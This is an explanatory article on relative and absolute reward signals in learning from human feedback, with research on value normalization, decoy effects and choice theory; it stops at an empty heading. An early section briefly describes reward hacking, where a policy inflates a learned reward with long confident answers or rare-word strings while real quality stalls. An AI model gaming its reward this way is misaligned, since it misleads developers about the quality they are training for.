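# Relative and absolute reward signals in learning from human preferences

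## What makes a learned reward absolute or relative?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody has a formula for scoring a condolence letter, so developers collect human judgments of sample answers and train a second model to predict them, then use its predictions as the reward. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. AI companies now use it alongside training whose rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

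A learned reward is absolute if an answer's score stays the same whatever other answers are present. It is relative if the score depends on the comparison set, meaning the other answers present when a person or program judges or scores the answer. A mark of 70 percent on an exam is absolute in this sense, while a student's rank in the class is relative. The two are easy to confuse, partly because a single training run usually contains both.

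### The training pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard three-step recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. First, developers take a language model that only continues text and train it on example answers until it responds to questions properly. Second, they collect judgments of competing answers and fit a reward model to those judgments. Third, the language model writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies usually repeat this process, revising the judgments and the reward model as they go.

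The judgments come in two main forms. A rating is a number that a judge gives to one answer on a fixed scale, say from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (excellent). A comparison is a judgment of which of two answers is better. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any ratings as extra information. A comparison can look like a rating, because a judge may also record it as a number from 1 to 5, where 1 means that answer A is much better and 5 means that answer B is much better. That number describes how the two answers compare, not whether either one is good. Developers usually reduce it to a record of which answer was better, so slight and strong preferences count the same.

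The model in training is called the policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Developers do not let the policy chase the reward freely. They subtract a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler), a cost for moving the policy's answer probabilities away from those of the starting model. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the objective, training maximizes the average over prompts x and answers y of

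R(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where R is the reward model's score and β sets the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

The penalty exists because of reward hacking, in which the policy raises the learned reward while the quality that the reward is meant to measure stalls or falls. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than before, and strings of rare words that score well because of a quirk in the reward model. Lambert discusses the problem as "over-optimization" and considers it unavoidable in RLHF, because a learned reward only approximates what people want.

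A score of 6 may be high for one prompt and low for another, so the score alone does not show whether training should encourage an answer. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than some baseline. They make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The baseline may be another network's prediction of the score or the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

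### Three answers worth 8, 6 and 4

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to one prompt 8, 6 and 4. There are several ways to express how well each answer did. The last column of the table shows what happens to the answer scored 6 when an answer scored 7 replaces the one scored 4.

| Measure | Answer worth 8 | Answer worth 6 | Answer worth 4 | The 6, after a 7 replaces the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
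| Raw score | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Score minus mean | +2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Range-normalized value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Divisively normalized value | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviations from mean | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Win rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The range-normalized value is a score's position between the lowest and highest scores in the group, so the 6 gets (6 − 4)/(8 − 4), or one half. The divisively normalized value is the score divided by the sum of all the scores, here 6/18. Both formulas come from research on how people learn the value of rewards, and *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Palminteri and Kahnt, 2023) tested them against each other. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean and is 1.63 in the original group. The win rate is the share of the other answers that an answer beats,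 if the higher score always wins.

The answer worth 6 has the same words, prompt and raw score as before, but its centred score has dropped from 0 to −1 and its win rate from one half to 0. An algorithm that uses the centred score as its advantage would have left this answer's probability unchanged in the original group but would push it down in the new one. Measured in standard deviations, the answer is now exactly as far below the mean as the 4 was in the original group. The new group's scores are also closer together, with a standard deviation of only 0.82, so the answer worth 8 is still 1.22 standard deviations above the mean even though its lead over the mean has halved.

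The relative measures depend on different features of the group. Suppose a fourth answer worth 5 is added to the original three. The divisive value of the 6 falls from 0.33 to 0.26 because the sum has grown. Its range-normalized value stays at one half because the lowest and highest scores have not changed. Its win rate rises to two thirds. Bavard and colleagues used the difference between the first two measures in their experiments. They varied the number of options because only the divisive formula lowers an option's value when others are added within the same range.

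### Changing the scale and changing the company

Invariance to changes of scale is easily confused with dependence on the comparison set. A measure is shift-invariant if adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and scale-invariant if multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. Both invariances describe how a measure responds when the scale changes and the answers are fixed, whereas dependence on the comparison set concerns how it responds when the answers change and the scale is fixed.

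| Measure | Shift-invariant | Scale-invariant | Depends on comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | no | no | no |
| Score minus mean | yes | no | yes |
| Range-normalized value | yes | yes | yes |
| Divisively normalized value | no | yes | yes |
| Standard deviations from mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Win rate | yes | yes | yes |

In the divisive row, adding 10 to every score lowers the top answer's share from 8/18 (0.44) to 18/48 (0.38), but doubling every score leaves it at 0.44.

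Scale invariance and relativity are different properties, and a signal can have one without the other. The score minus the mean is relative because it depends on the comparison set, but it isn't scale-invariant, since it doubles when all the scores double. A signal that records only whether an answer scored above zero stays the same when the scores are multiplied by any positive number. It is therefore scale-invariant, but it isn't relative, because changes in the other answers don't affect it.

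A reward can be absolute even if its zero and unit are arbitrary. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) recall a classical result from economics that a rational agent's preferences between gambles determine its utilities only up to a shift and a positive rescaling. Utility therefore has no natural zero or unit. The same is true of everyday temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, yet a room at 20 degrees is at 20 degrees however warm the room next door is.

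Without a penalty, adding a constant to every reward (moving the zero) or multiplying every reward by a positive constant (changing the unit) doesn't change which policy is best. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) spells out this standard fact of optimal control. Under a KL penalty, adding a constant still has no effect, but rescaling is harmless only if β changes by the same factor, as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows. In the example, the best policy under the penalty takes the starting model's odds of the 8 over the 6 and multiplies them by e^((8 − 6)/β). With β at 2, that factor is about 2.7. Adding 10 to every score leaves it at 2.7, while doubling every score raises it to 7.4. Doubling β as well returns it to 2.7.

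A wrong scale therefore affects every answer in the same way, and a developer can correct it by adjusting β. Adjusting β cannot undo the change in the score of the answer worth 6 when the 7 was added, because that change depended on which group the answer was in. This dependence matters less for the centred score over many groups, because an answer is compared with both strong and weak rivals. Lambert shows that subtracting the group's mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to subtracting the average of the other answers, which does not bias the average update. This guarantee does not extend to win rates and standard deviations, since they change the gaps between answers as well as the zero point.

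### The comparison set and the situation

An absolute reward can still depend on the situation, meaning the features of the prompt or task that properly bear on how good an answer is. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) points out that the better response to a technical question may depend on the user's education, the better response to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor, and the better advice on etiquette on where the user lives. An explanation of a drug's side effects might deserve an 8 when a patient asks and a 4 when a pharmacologist does, and the reward can still be absolute. It stops being absolute only when an answer's score changes with the other answer it is compared to, while the user, the question and the purpose stay the same.

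The distinction between absolute and relative rewards is not always clear. Imagine a judge who gives an answer 8 points, then reads a competing answer, realizes that the first one states the wrong dose, and cuts its score to 3. The comparison set changed the score by revealing a fact that had been true all along, and a judge who already knew the right dose would have given a 3 both times. This kind of dependence is a good reason to show judges more than one answer. In the example above, by contrast, nobody learned anything about the answer worth 6 when the 7 replaced the 4.

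Developers sometimes deliberately use the comparison set as a stand-in for the situation. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes a language model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that responses could grow rapidly longer during RLHF. The developers added a bonus for brevity, but measured each response's length against other responses to the same prompt, because a fixed length penalty would count against responses to complex problems. This is sensible, since the other responses give a rough idea of how long an answer to that prompt needs to be. But they are only a proxy, and if every response in the group is too long, the shortest still gets a bonus.

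### Where a signal becomes relative

A signal can become relative at three stages: in the hands of the judge, in the reward model, or in the training algorithm.

At the judging stage, any request for a comparison makes the signal relative. Lambert stresses that the answer a judge chooses is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes all of them are wrong. The signal is still relative when the judge is a language model, though a numerical scale can hide this. *AffectOmni* (2026), on training a model to reason about emotion in social scenes and art, describes a judge model that receives all the candidate answers to a prompt together and scores each from 1 to 10 relative to the rest. This is meant to avoid a problem with scoring answers one at a time, where the judge's standards can drift and its scores can bunch together, so that answers of different quality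 get similar scores. The joint scores look like ratings, but each one depends on the other answers in the group.

The standard reward model turns relative judgments into an absolute score. Developers train it on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. This leaves the zero point arbitrary. After training, however, the reward model scores one answer to one prompt at a time. An answer that scores 6 still scores 6 when a competing answer that scores 4 is replaced by one that scores 7, because the competing answer is not part of the input. Other reward models compare answers. Nemotron 3 Nano's developers used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its verdicts, on 16 responses per prompt. Comparing every pair of those responses would take 120 comparisons, and each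 response's score would depend on the other 15.

The training algorithm can make an absolute signal relative. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 using a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The checklist is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and an answer's score doesn't depend on the other answers. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then converts each score to the number of standard deviations from the mean for a group of answers to the same prompt. For tasks without reliable correct answers, *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) replaces the reward model's scores with ranks within the group, arguing that the scores are unstable. The paper concedes that relative advantages "may occasionally diverge from absolute correctness". This can happen because the best of several bad answers gets the same rank as the best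 of several good ones.

A developer who trains a standard reward model on comparisons and then runs GRPO has a signal that is relative when judges compare answers, absolute when the reward model scores them, and relative again when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The distinction matters because some of these stages are easier to change than others. The developer can replace the group's average with another baseline by changing the training code and running it again. A set of comparisons is harder to fix, because the judges never recorded how good either answer was.

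## Do people and animals learn absolute or relative values?

Asking judges for ratings instead of comparisons helps only if the judges have an absolute value to report. Neuroscientists and psychologists have tested whether people and animals store an option's value on its own or relative to the options around it. Most of these experiments used snacks, juice or small sums of money. The results lean toward relative values. Researchers disagree about the formula for rescaling an option's value to its context, and some now suspect that habit explains much of the apparent rescaling.

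### Why neurons might encode relative values

Researchers first proposed divisive normalization, the best-known formula for relative coding, to describe neurons in the early visual cortex, and have since reported it in other senses, in attention and in decision making (Louie and Glimcher, 2019). A simple case of relative coding is the retina, which encodes brightness relative to the average light around it. As Webb, Glimcher and Louie point out in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, black type on white newsprint looks the same in a dark room and in bright sun, although the page may reflect orders of magnitude more light outdoors.

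To apply the idea to choice, Webb and colleagues write the neural activity that stands for option i as

v_i / (σ + ω × (v_1^β + … + v_N^β)^(1/β))

Here v_i is the option's value when a person considers it alone. The constant σ controls how activity levels off as values rise, ω sets how strongly the options suppress one another, and β sets how much the largest values dominate the sum. When σ is 0 and both ω and β are 1, the formula gives each option's share of the total value.

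Two options worth 8 and 6 then have shares of 0.57 and 0.43, a gap of 0.14. Adding an option worth 4 narrows the gap to 0.11. The ratio between the two shares stays the same, so a person who chose options in proportion to their shares would still favor the 8 over the 6 by the same odds. But neurons fire somewhat at random, and if the randomness stays the same size while the gap shrinks, the chooser will more often mistake the 6 for the better option. That would violate a standard assumption of choice theory, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which holds that adding a third option does not change the relative preference between the first two.

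The usual explanation for such a code is the efficient coding hypothesis, which Glimcher (2022) defines as the proposal that neural codes carry as much information per spike as possible. A neuron's firing rate is limited, and firing uses energy. Suppose a neuron can fire between 0 and 100 times a second and has to represent rewards from 0 to 1,000. On a fixed scale, rewards of 50 and 60 would differ by one spike a second, and noise would hide the difference. If all the rewards currently available lie between 40 and 70, the neuron could spread those 30 units over its whole range, and the same two rewards would differ by about 33 spikes a second. However, a given firing rate would then stand for different values as the range of rewards changed.

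In Quanta Magazine's *The Neuroscience Behind Bad Decisions* (2016), Glimcher said that "choice sets have a lot of shared information" and that normalization removes the redundant part. Glimcher added that this often surprises people who study choice, but not engineers who work with adaptive systems.

This is a good argument for some kind of rescaling, but not for the divisive formula in particular. The example with 40 and 70 uses range normalization. Soltani and colleagues (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, start from similar biological limits and arrive at a range model, so choosing between the formulas requires experiments.

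### The snack experiment and its failed replication

The main behavioral evidence for divisive normalization comes from an experiment that Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher published in 2013. Forty people who had fasted for four hours first bid between $0 and $4 for each of 30 snacks, in an auction whose rules made it in their interest to bid honestly. Each person then chose from 250 different sets of three snacks. Two snacks in each set came from that person's ten favorites and the third from the other twenty.

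The researchers wanted to know whether the value of the third snack affected the choice between the top two, and it seemed to. Webb and colleagues, who reanalyzed the data, report that people with more valuable third snacks chose their best snack nearly 20 percent less often and their second-best nearly 15 percent more often. They caution that this comparison between people could mislead, because those people's top two snacks might also have been closer in value. But a comparison across individual choices that accounted for the gap between the top two gave a similar result. As the third snack's value rose toward that of the others, people became worse at picking the best, though the effect partly reversed at the third snack's highest values.

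Range normalization predicts the opposite, because raising the worst of three options narrows the range and so makes the gap between the other two a larger share of it. With options worth 8, 6 and 4, the top two are half the range apart, but with 8, 6 and 5 they are two thirds of it apart. Webb and colleagues found that the divisive formula fitted the snack choices better. They also ran a new experiment with larger sets, and the chance of choosing the best item fell by up to 20 percent in the largest ones. A divisive model fitted only to the first experiment predicted these new choices better than a range model fitted to the new choices themselves.

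The original effect later failed to replicate. Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, repeated the snack experiment with a preregistered plan. Among the 102 people in their main analysis, the third snack's value had practically no effect on which of the top two they chose. A second experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 37 people, also found no effect. Its data were 158 times as probable if the third snack had no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified.

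Gluth and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the original analyses. Louie's team had measured the third snack's value as a fraction of the average value of the top two. That fraction can be high only when the top two are close in value to the third, and so to each other. People make more mistakes when choosing between options of similar value, whether or not their brains normalize. When Gluth and colleagues simulated choosers who did not normalize, a simple test using this fraction still detected an effect in 27 percent of runs. The same test using the snack's raw value did so in about 2 percent. The raw-value test also detected normalization in 85 percent of the runs in which the simulated choosers did normalize, so the null result was probably not due to too little data.

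Louie asked for further analyses, and Gluth and colleagues concluded that none of them supported the theory. Webb, Glimcher and Louie disputed this conclusion in a published reply. In *How does value distract?*, a commentary on the replication, Summerfield and Dumbalska called the failure to replicate convincing and the methods exemplary, but noted that it did not refute all of the original evidence. Louie's team had found the same effect in monkeys, and nobody had challenged that finding.

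Gluth and colleagues prefer an explanation based on attention, in which valuable options draw the eye and slow the decision down. In their replication, people took longer to choose when the third snack was more valuable. The idea came from an earlier project, *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (2018), in which Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp investigated a rival claim that a better third option makes people *more* accurate. They ran four experiments in which 147 people chose between gambles under time pressure. A more valuable third option did not reliably change the odds between the other two in either direction, but it slowed people down and led some of them to pick it even though the screen marked it as unavailable. Attention is a less natural explanation for the monkeys because, as Summerfield and Dumbalska observe, the animals responded about ten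 times faster than the people and were even more prone to the effect.

Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making*, argue from data collected at three sites that a third option has both harmful and helpful effects on decisions. Kohl and colleagues (2023), in *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, still saw little consensus on whether a third option makes decisions worse or better. Divisive normalization is therefore a serious hypothesis about how people choose among familiar goods, but the behavioral evidence for it is shaky.

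### What monkeys' neurons and choices add

Recordings from single neurons avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare the formulas with firing rates directly. In *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018) recorded 101 neurons from two monkeys, in a part of the frontal lobe that responds to reward. The monkeys chose between a guaranteed amount of water and a 50 percent chance of another amount. In about a quarter of the recordings, firing rose with the value of one option and fell with the value of the other. A version of the divisive formula fitted these recordings better than range normalization or a simple difference, and explained about 40 percent of the variation in average firing across the 20 pairs of options.

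The same formula fitted poorly when the monkeys had no real choice because only one of the two options would pay out. Normalization therefore looks more like something that happens during a decision than a fixed property of how the brain stores value.

*Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie, 2018) extended the theory to include rewards an animal has recently encountered, as well as the options currently on offer. Its model links a fast circuit and a slow one. The fast circuit divides each option's value by the activity of the current options, much as in the earlier theory. The slow circuit does the same over many trials and feeds into the fast circuit's denominator, so rewards from the last few minutes also suppress the response to the current options.

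They tested this on two monkeys choosing between amounts of two juices. They mixed trials that stayed the same throughout the experiment with trials in which the amounts varied either a little or a lot around the same average. On the unchanging trials, both monkeys chose the better offer more consistently when the amounts in the other trials varied little. Their preference between the juices, measured by the exchange rate at which they were indifferent, did not change detectably. Khaw, Glimcher and Louie make a similar case for people's valuations of single items in *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process*.

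### Learning the value of unfamiliar symbols

People remember how a snack tastes from before the experiment, so options that mean nothing at the start are a stronger test of what people learn during it. Bavard and colleagues ran eight experiments with such options, in which a total of 500 people played for small amounts of money.

In the first three experiments, 150 people learned about ten abstract symbols. Each symbol gave a number of points that varied slightly around a fixed average. The symbols always appeared in the same groups, or contexts, and each of the four contexts came up 45 times. Two contexts had a narrow range of averages, from 14 to 50 points, and two had a wide range, from 14 to 86. For each range, one context had two symbols and the other had a third symbol with an average in the middle. After most choices, people saw what every symbol in the group would have given.

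In the transfer phase that followed, the researchers paired every symbol with every other, including symbols from different contexts, and asked people to pick the more valuable one. They gave no feedback, so people had to rely on what they had already learned. People would have chosen by points if they had stored the average points, but would have made particular mistakes, which differ between the two formulas, if they had stored normalized values.

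| Symbol's average points | Other symbols in its context | Range-normalized value | Divisively normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 14 and 32 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 86 | 14 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 86 | 14 and 50 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 14 and 86 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 14 and 50 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

In the wide context, adding a middle symbol cuts the divisive value of the symbol worth 86 by a third but leaves its range-normalized value at 1. If people normalized divisively, they should have liked the best symbol of a three-symbol context much less than the equally valuable best symbol of a two-symbol context.

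They did not, and if anything they liked it slightly more. Neither formula predicts this, but it is much stronger evidence against the divisive one. Three of the symbols in the table gave 50 points on average, yet people chose the one that had been the middle symbol in the wide context less often than the two that had been the best in their narrow contexts. A learner who stored range-normalized values would have reason to do this, but an absolute learner would not.

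Two other results did not fit simple range normalization. First, people preferred the symbols averaging 86 points to those averaging 50 that had been best in their contexts. Range normalization gives all of these symbols a value of 1, so the preference suggests that people kept some information about the actual points. The preference was much weaker than it would have been if they had remembered the averages accurately. Second, people liked the middle symbols hardly more than the worst ones, whereas range normalization gives them a value halfway between the worst and the best.

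To deal with the middle symbols, Bavard and colleagues raised the range-normalized value to a power, estimated separately for each person. The average power was about 3. Any positive power leaves the top and bottom of the range at 1 and 0, but a power of 3 lowers a middle value of 0.5 to about 0.13. This nonlinear weighting improved the fit considerably, but it doesn't explain the pattern.

The researchers then fitted each model to the learning phase and scored how well it predicted the transfer choices, with scores closer to zero being better. The average scores were −117 for range normalization, −143 for divisive normalization and −275 for the model without normalization. The nonlinear version of the range model did best, at −98. Range normalization again did better than the other two models in three further experiments with a different narrow range, but there the unnormalized model had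 a better median score (−125) than the divisive model (−141). The unnormalized model's average scores were poor partly because it fitted some participants very badly.

The last two experiments, with 200 people, examined the middle symbols, which people had almost never chosen during learning because a better symbol was always available. The researchers blocked the best symbol on half or three quarters of the trials in some contexts, so people often had to settle for the middle one. They later valued those middle symbols about as highly as simple range normalization implies. Choosing a symbol seems to have made people value it more, even though they saw every symbol's payoff whether or not they chose it.

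Bavard and colleagues also asked people to rate each symbol alone, on a scale from 0 to 100 points. The true answer was a number that had appeared on the screen dozens of times, but the ratings showed the same distortions as the choices. People gave different ratings to symbols that all averaged 50, depending on how each had compared with the others in its context, and the researchers could reproduce the pattern of choices almost perfectly from the ratings. Asking for an absolute rating didn't recover an absolute value, because the distortion had entered during learning.

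Bavard and colleagues limit their conclusion to values that people learn from experience, and they accept that divisive normalization may hold for options whose worth people can read off a description or a picture. *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect* (Daviet and Webb, 2019) offers some support for that. Range weighting implies that adding a decoy whose features fall inside the existing range won't affect relative choices, but Daviet and Webb added such a decoy and found an effect.

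### What relative learning costs

Rescaling does no harm to choices within a context and probably helps. In the first three of Bavard and colleagues' experiments, people picked the best symbol about as reliably in narrow contexts as in wide ones. A learner who stretches small differences to fill the scale can learn from them as easily as from large ones.

Learning relative values does harm when options leave the context in which the person learned about them. Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri showed this in *Two sides of the same coin* (2021), with 800 participants. In some contexts, both symbols gave either 10 points or nothing. In others, both gave either 1 point or nothing. In every context, the better symbol gave points 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent, so the worse 10-point symbol was worth 2.5 points on average and the better 1-point symbol only 0.75. When a later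 phase paired these two, people more often than not chose the 1-point symbol, which had been the better option in its original context.

The same team made a less obvious prediction from efficient coding, that easier learning conditions should lead to more rescaling and thus to more mistakes later. The results confirmed this. Conditions that improved performance during learning could lead to worse choices afterwards.

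People's values can become less relative. Bavard and colleagues cite one study in which people moved toward absolute values as they learned that these earned more reward, and another in which a shift of attention had a similar effect. Context still had some influence in both studies.

### Or do people just repeat themselves?

All of these models assume that people rescale the rewards they see. In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) propose a simpler account, in which people learn from the raw rewards and also develop a tendency to repeat whatever they have often chosen in a context. They point out that range normalization requires a learner to keep track of the payoffs of all the alternatives, which people outside a laboratory often cannot see.

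One of their tasks shows how this could work. In one context, people chose between A, which paid out 70 percent of the time, and B, which paid out 50 percent. In the other, they chose between C, which also paid out 70 percent of the time, and D, which paid out only 20 percent. A and C are equally good, but C is much easier to recognize as the better option in its pair, so people settle on it sooner and choose it more often. When A is later paired with C, people favor C because they have had more practice choosing it. Someone who saw only that last choice might conclude that people had learned a higher value for C because its alternative was weak.

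Wagner and colleagues ran nine similar tasks with 351 people and reanalyzed six older datasets. People later chose options more often, and valued them more highly, when they had repeated those options more often in their original context. A model combining reward learning with repetition beat every alternative they tried, including divisive normalization and several forms of range normalization.

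The reanalysis included the two experiments in which Bavard and colleagues blocked the best symbol. Repetition accounts well for the main result of those experiments, since people came to value the middle symbols once they had to choose them. It could also account for much of the earlier pattern, because people had rarely chosen the middle 50 in the wide context and had nearly always chosen the best 50s in the narrow contexts. Because repetition leaves the raw rewards unchanged, it is also consistent with people preferring an 86 to a 50 when each was the best in its context. It has more trouble explaining the slight preference for the best symbols of three-symbol contexts, which people had picked less reliably during learning than the best symbols of pairs. Wagner and colleagues did not reanalyze the experiments that compared pairs with threes.

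If the repetition account is right, calling the learned values relative is partly a mistake. People would have a roughly absolute sense of the reward, plus a habit of repeating earlier choices. The habit would still be a practical problem, because a habit formed with one set of alternatives distorts choices among others. Wagner and colleagues found its effect in people's valuations too.

### Language models and trained rewards

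Language models show a similar bias. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Yax and Palminteri had several models learn the values of options from outcomes listed in the prompt, then choose among new combinations. The models behaved as though they had stored relative values. When the researchers added explicit comparisons of the outcomes to the prompt, the models chose better within the original sets but worse in new ones, the same trade-off seen in people. The tested models are now several generations old, but the finding still matters for developers who use language models as judges, because it suggests that replacing the human judge would not by itself remove the influence of context.

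The case for normalization in the brain depends on the limits of neurons, so it doesn't show that a trained reward should also be relative. Neurons are noisy, consume energy and can fire only so fast. Webb and colleagues argue that divisive normalization leads to the fewest possible errors given those limits, but they add, "In the absence of constraints, such behaviour can be strictly termed inefficient." A reward model's output is a number in a computer. Storing 600 for one answer takes no more energy than storing 6 for another, and neither number has to be scaled to the current range of answers.

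The experiments bear on how far to trust the judgments used to train a reward model. A judge who has learned what counts as a good answer from one batch may apply that batch's standards to the next, even when rating answers one at a time. But the analogy is limited, because the people in these experiments could rely only on their memory of what a meaningless symbol had paid, while a judge can read the answer and check, for example, whether a dose is right.

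## Does adding a third option change which of two people prefer?

A third option can change which of two others people choose, even if almost nobody picks the third. Divisive normalization, the theory behind the snack experiments, predicts that a valuable third option makes people choose less consistently between the other two. In the effects that marketing researchers study, the third option helps one of the two at the expense of the other. These effects matter for learned rewards because the usual reward model assumes that they don't happen.

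### Three effects and two beers

Suppose a shop sells two beers in six-packs. One costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100. The other costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Neither is better on both counts, so the choice depends on how much a buyer cares about quality. The shop then adds a third beer.

| Third beer | How it compares | Name of the effect | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
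| $1.80, quality 40 | Clearly worse than the $1.80 beer, but cheaper than the $2.60 one | Attraction or decoy effect | The original $1.80 beer gains |
| $3.40, quality 90 | Dearer and better than both | Compromise effect | The $2.60 beer, now in the middle, gains |
| $2.65, quality 71 | Almost the same as the $2.60 beer | Similarity effect | The $2.60 beer loses the most buyers |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A decoy is a third option that only one of the original two dominates. Researchers call the option that dominates the decoy the target and the other original option the competitor.

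### The original decoy experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, used the two original beers and the decoy from the first row of the table. They asked 153 business students to choose among options in six categories: beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option was described by two numbers. Different groups saw decoys in different positions, so the same beer was the target for some students and the competitor for others.

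Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The effect was smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers. The target's share was 56 percent with the decoy and 53 percent without it. About 2 percent of the choices in this comparison went to the decoy.

Huber and colleagues concluded that range normalization could not fully explain the effect of adding a decoy. With only two beers, the $2.60 beer's 20-point lead in quality is the whole range. A decoy with a quality of 40 stretches the range to 30 points, so the same lead fills only two thirds of it and may seem less impressive. If that were the full explanation, a decoy with a quality of 30 should work even better, because it cuts the lead to half the range. But when the researchers tried both kinds, each raised the target's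 share by about 13 points.

They also suggested that people might compare the options in pairs and choose the one with the most wins. The target always beats the decoy, but the competitor may not, so adding the decoy favors the target.

### Numbers, pictures and Kool-Aid

Dozens of later experiments found the effect, but nearly all of them described products with numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies that tested whether the effect still occurs when people can see or taste what they are choosing. Some studies offered the same choice in two forms. They showed the chance of winning a gamble as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating or a photograph.

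| Choice | Target's share with numbers, before and after adding the decoy | Target's share with pictures, before and after adding the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of gambles | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Second pair of gambles | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The fall for televisions with photographs was not quite statistically significant, and a repeat with about 4,000 web users found no decoy effect when they saw pictures. Across the project, the decoy had a significant effect in four of the five cases that used only numbers, two of the five that added a picture or verbal description, and none of the 27 that let people experience or see at least one feature directly. Sometimes the decoy seemed to make people less likely to choose the target. When the researchers added a watery grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal grape and normal cherry, the share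 choosing normal grape fell from 53 to 39 percent, though this fall was also just short of significance.

Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate some well-known results. In one earlier experiment, 59 MBA students chose between magazine subscriptions. Adding a print-only option at the same price as the print-and-web subscription raised the share choosing print-and-web from 43 to 72 percent. The replication used the same materials with 256 people at a picnic, and that share went from 26 to 23 percent.

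*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites another set of failures to reproduce the decoy effect, which Yang and Lynn reported in 2014, and a reply from Huber's team. Valkanova and Yordanov agree with the reply that the effect is reproducible when researchers keep to the main features of the original design. They also list reports of decoy effects in recruiters' judgments of candidates on video, and in monkeys, frogs and an amoeba-like organism. The non-human subjects weren't reading numbers, so numbers can't be strictly necessary for the effect.

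A decoy works mainly when people compare options by numbers, such as price and quality ratings, so it is a much smaller threat to preference data than the textbooks suggest. A labeler who reads two essays judges them directly, much as someone judges two drinks by tasting them. The risk is probably greater when the labeler sees each answer with its marks for accuracy and clarity, because those marks can be compared in the same way as price and quality ratings.

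### What independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out

Stated exactly, IIA requires the ratio between the chances of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Reward models satisfy it by construction. When a query has several answers, the standard model gives the chance that a person picks answer x as

P(x) = e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all the answers in the query)

where r is an answer's reward. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The odds of x over y are always e^(r(x) − r(y)), and no third answer appears in that expression.

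*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. Its example uses "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at a person's favorite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" should each get half the choices when they are the only options. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' choices without changing the dog lovers', leaving "dog" with 50 percent and the other two with 25 percent each. This doubles the odds of "dog" over "cat", from 1:1 to 2:1. A model that satisfies IIA has to keep those odds at 1:1, so if "cat" and "feline" are equally popular, it gives each of the three words a third of the choices.

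The decoy effect also violates IIA. In Huber and colleagues' two-week comparison, the odds of choosing the target over the competitor were about 1.1 to 1 without the decoy and 1.35 to 1 with it. The decoy effect violates a weaker condition too, called regularity, under which adding an option can never raise another option's chance of being chosen. The similarity effect is compatible with regularity, since adding "feline" only takes choices away from "cat".

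Everyone in the pet example is rational and has a fixed preference. IIA fails because the population is mixed and two of the options are interchangeable. A reward model can therefore go wrong even if Frederick and colleagues are right that decoys rarely sway people unless the options are presented in tables of numbers.

### How a reward model can favor the less popular answer

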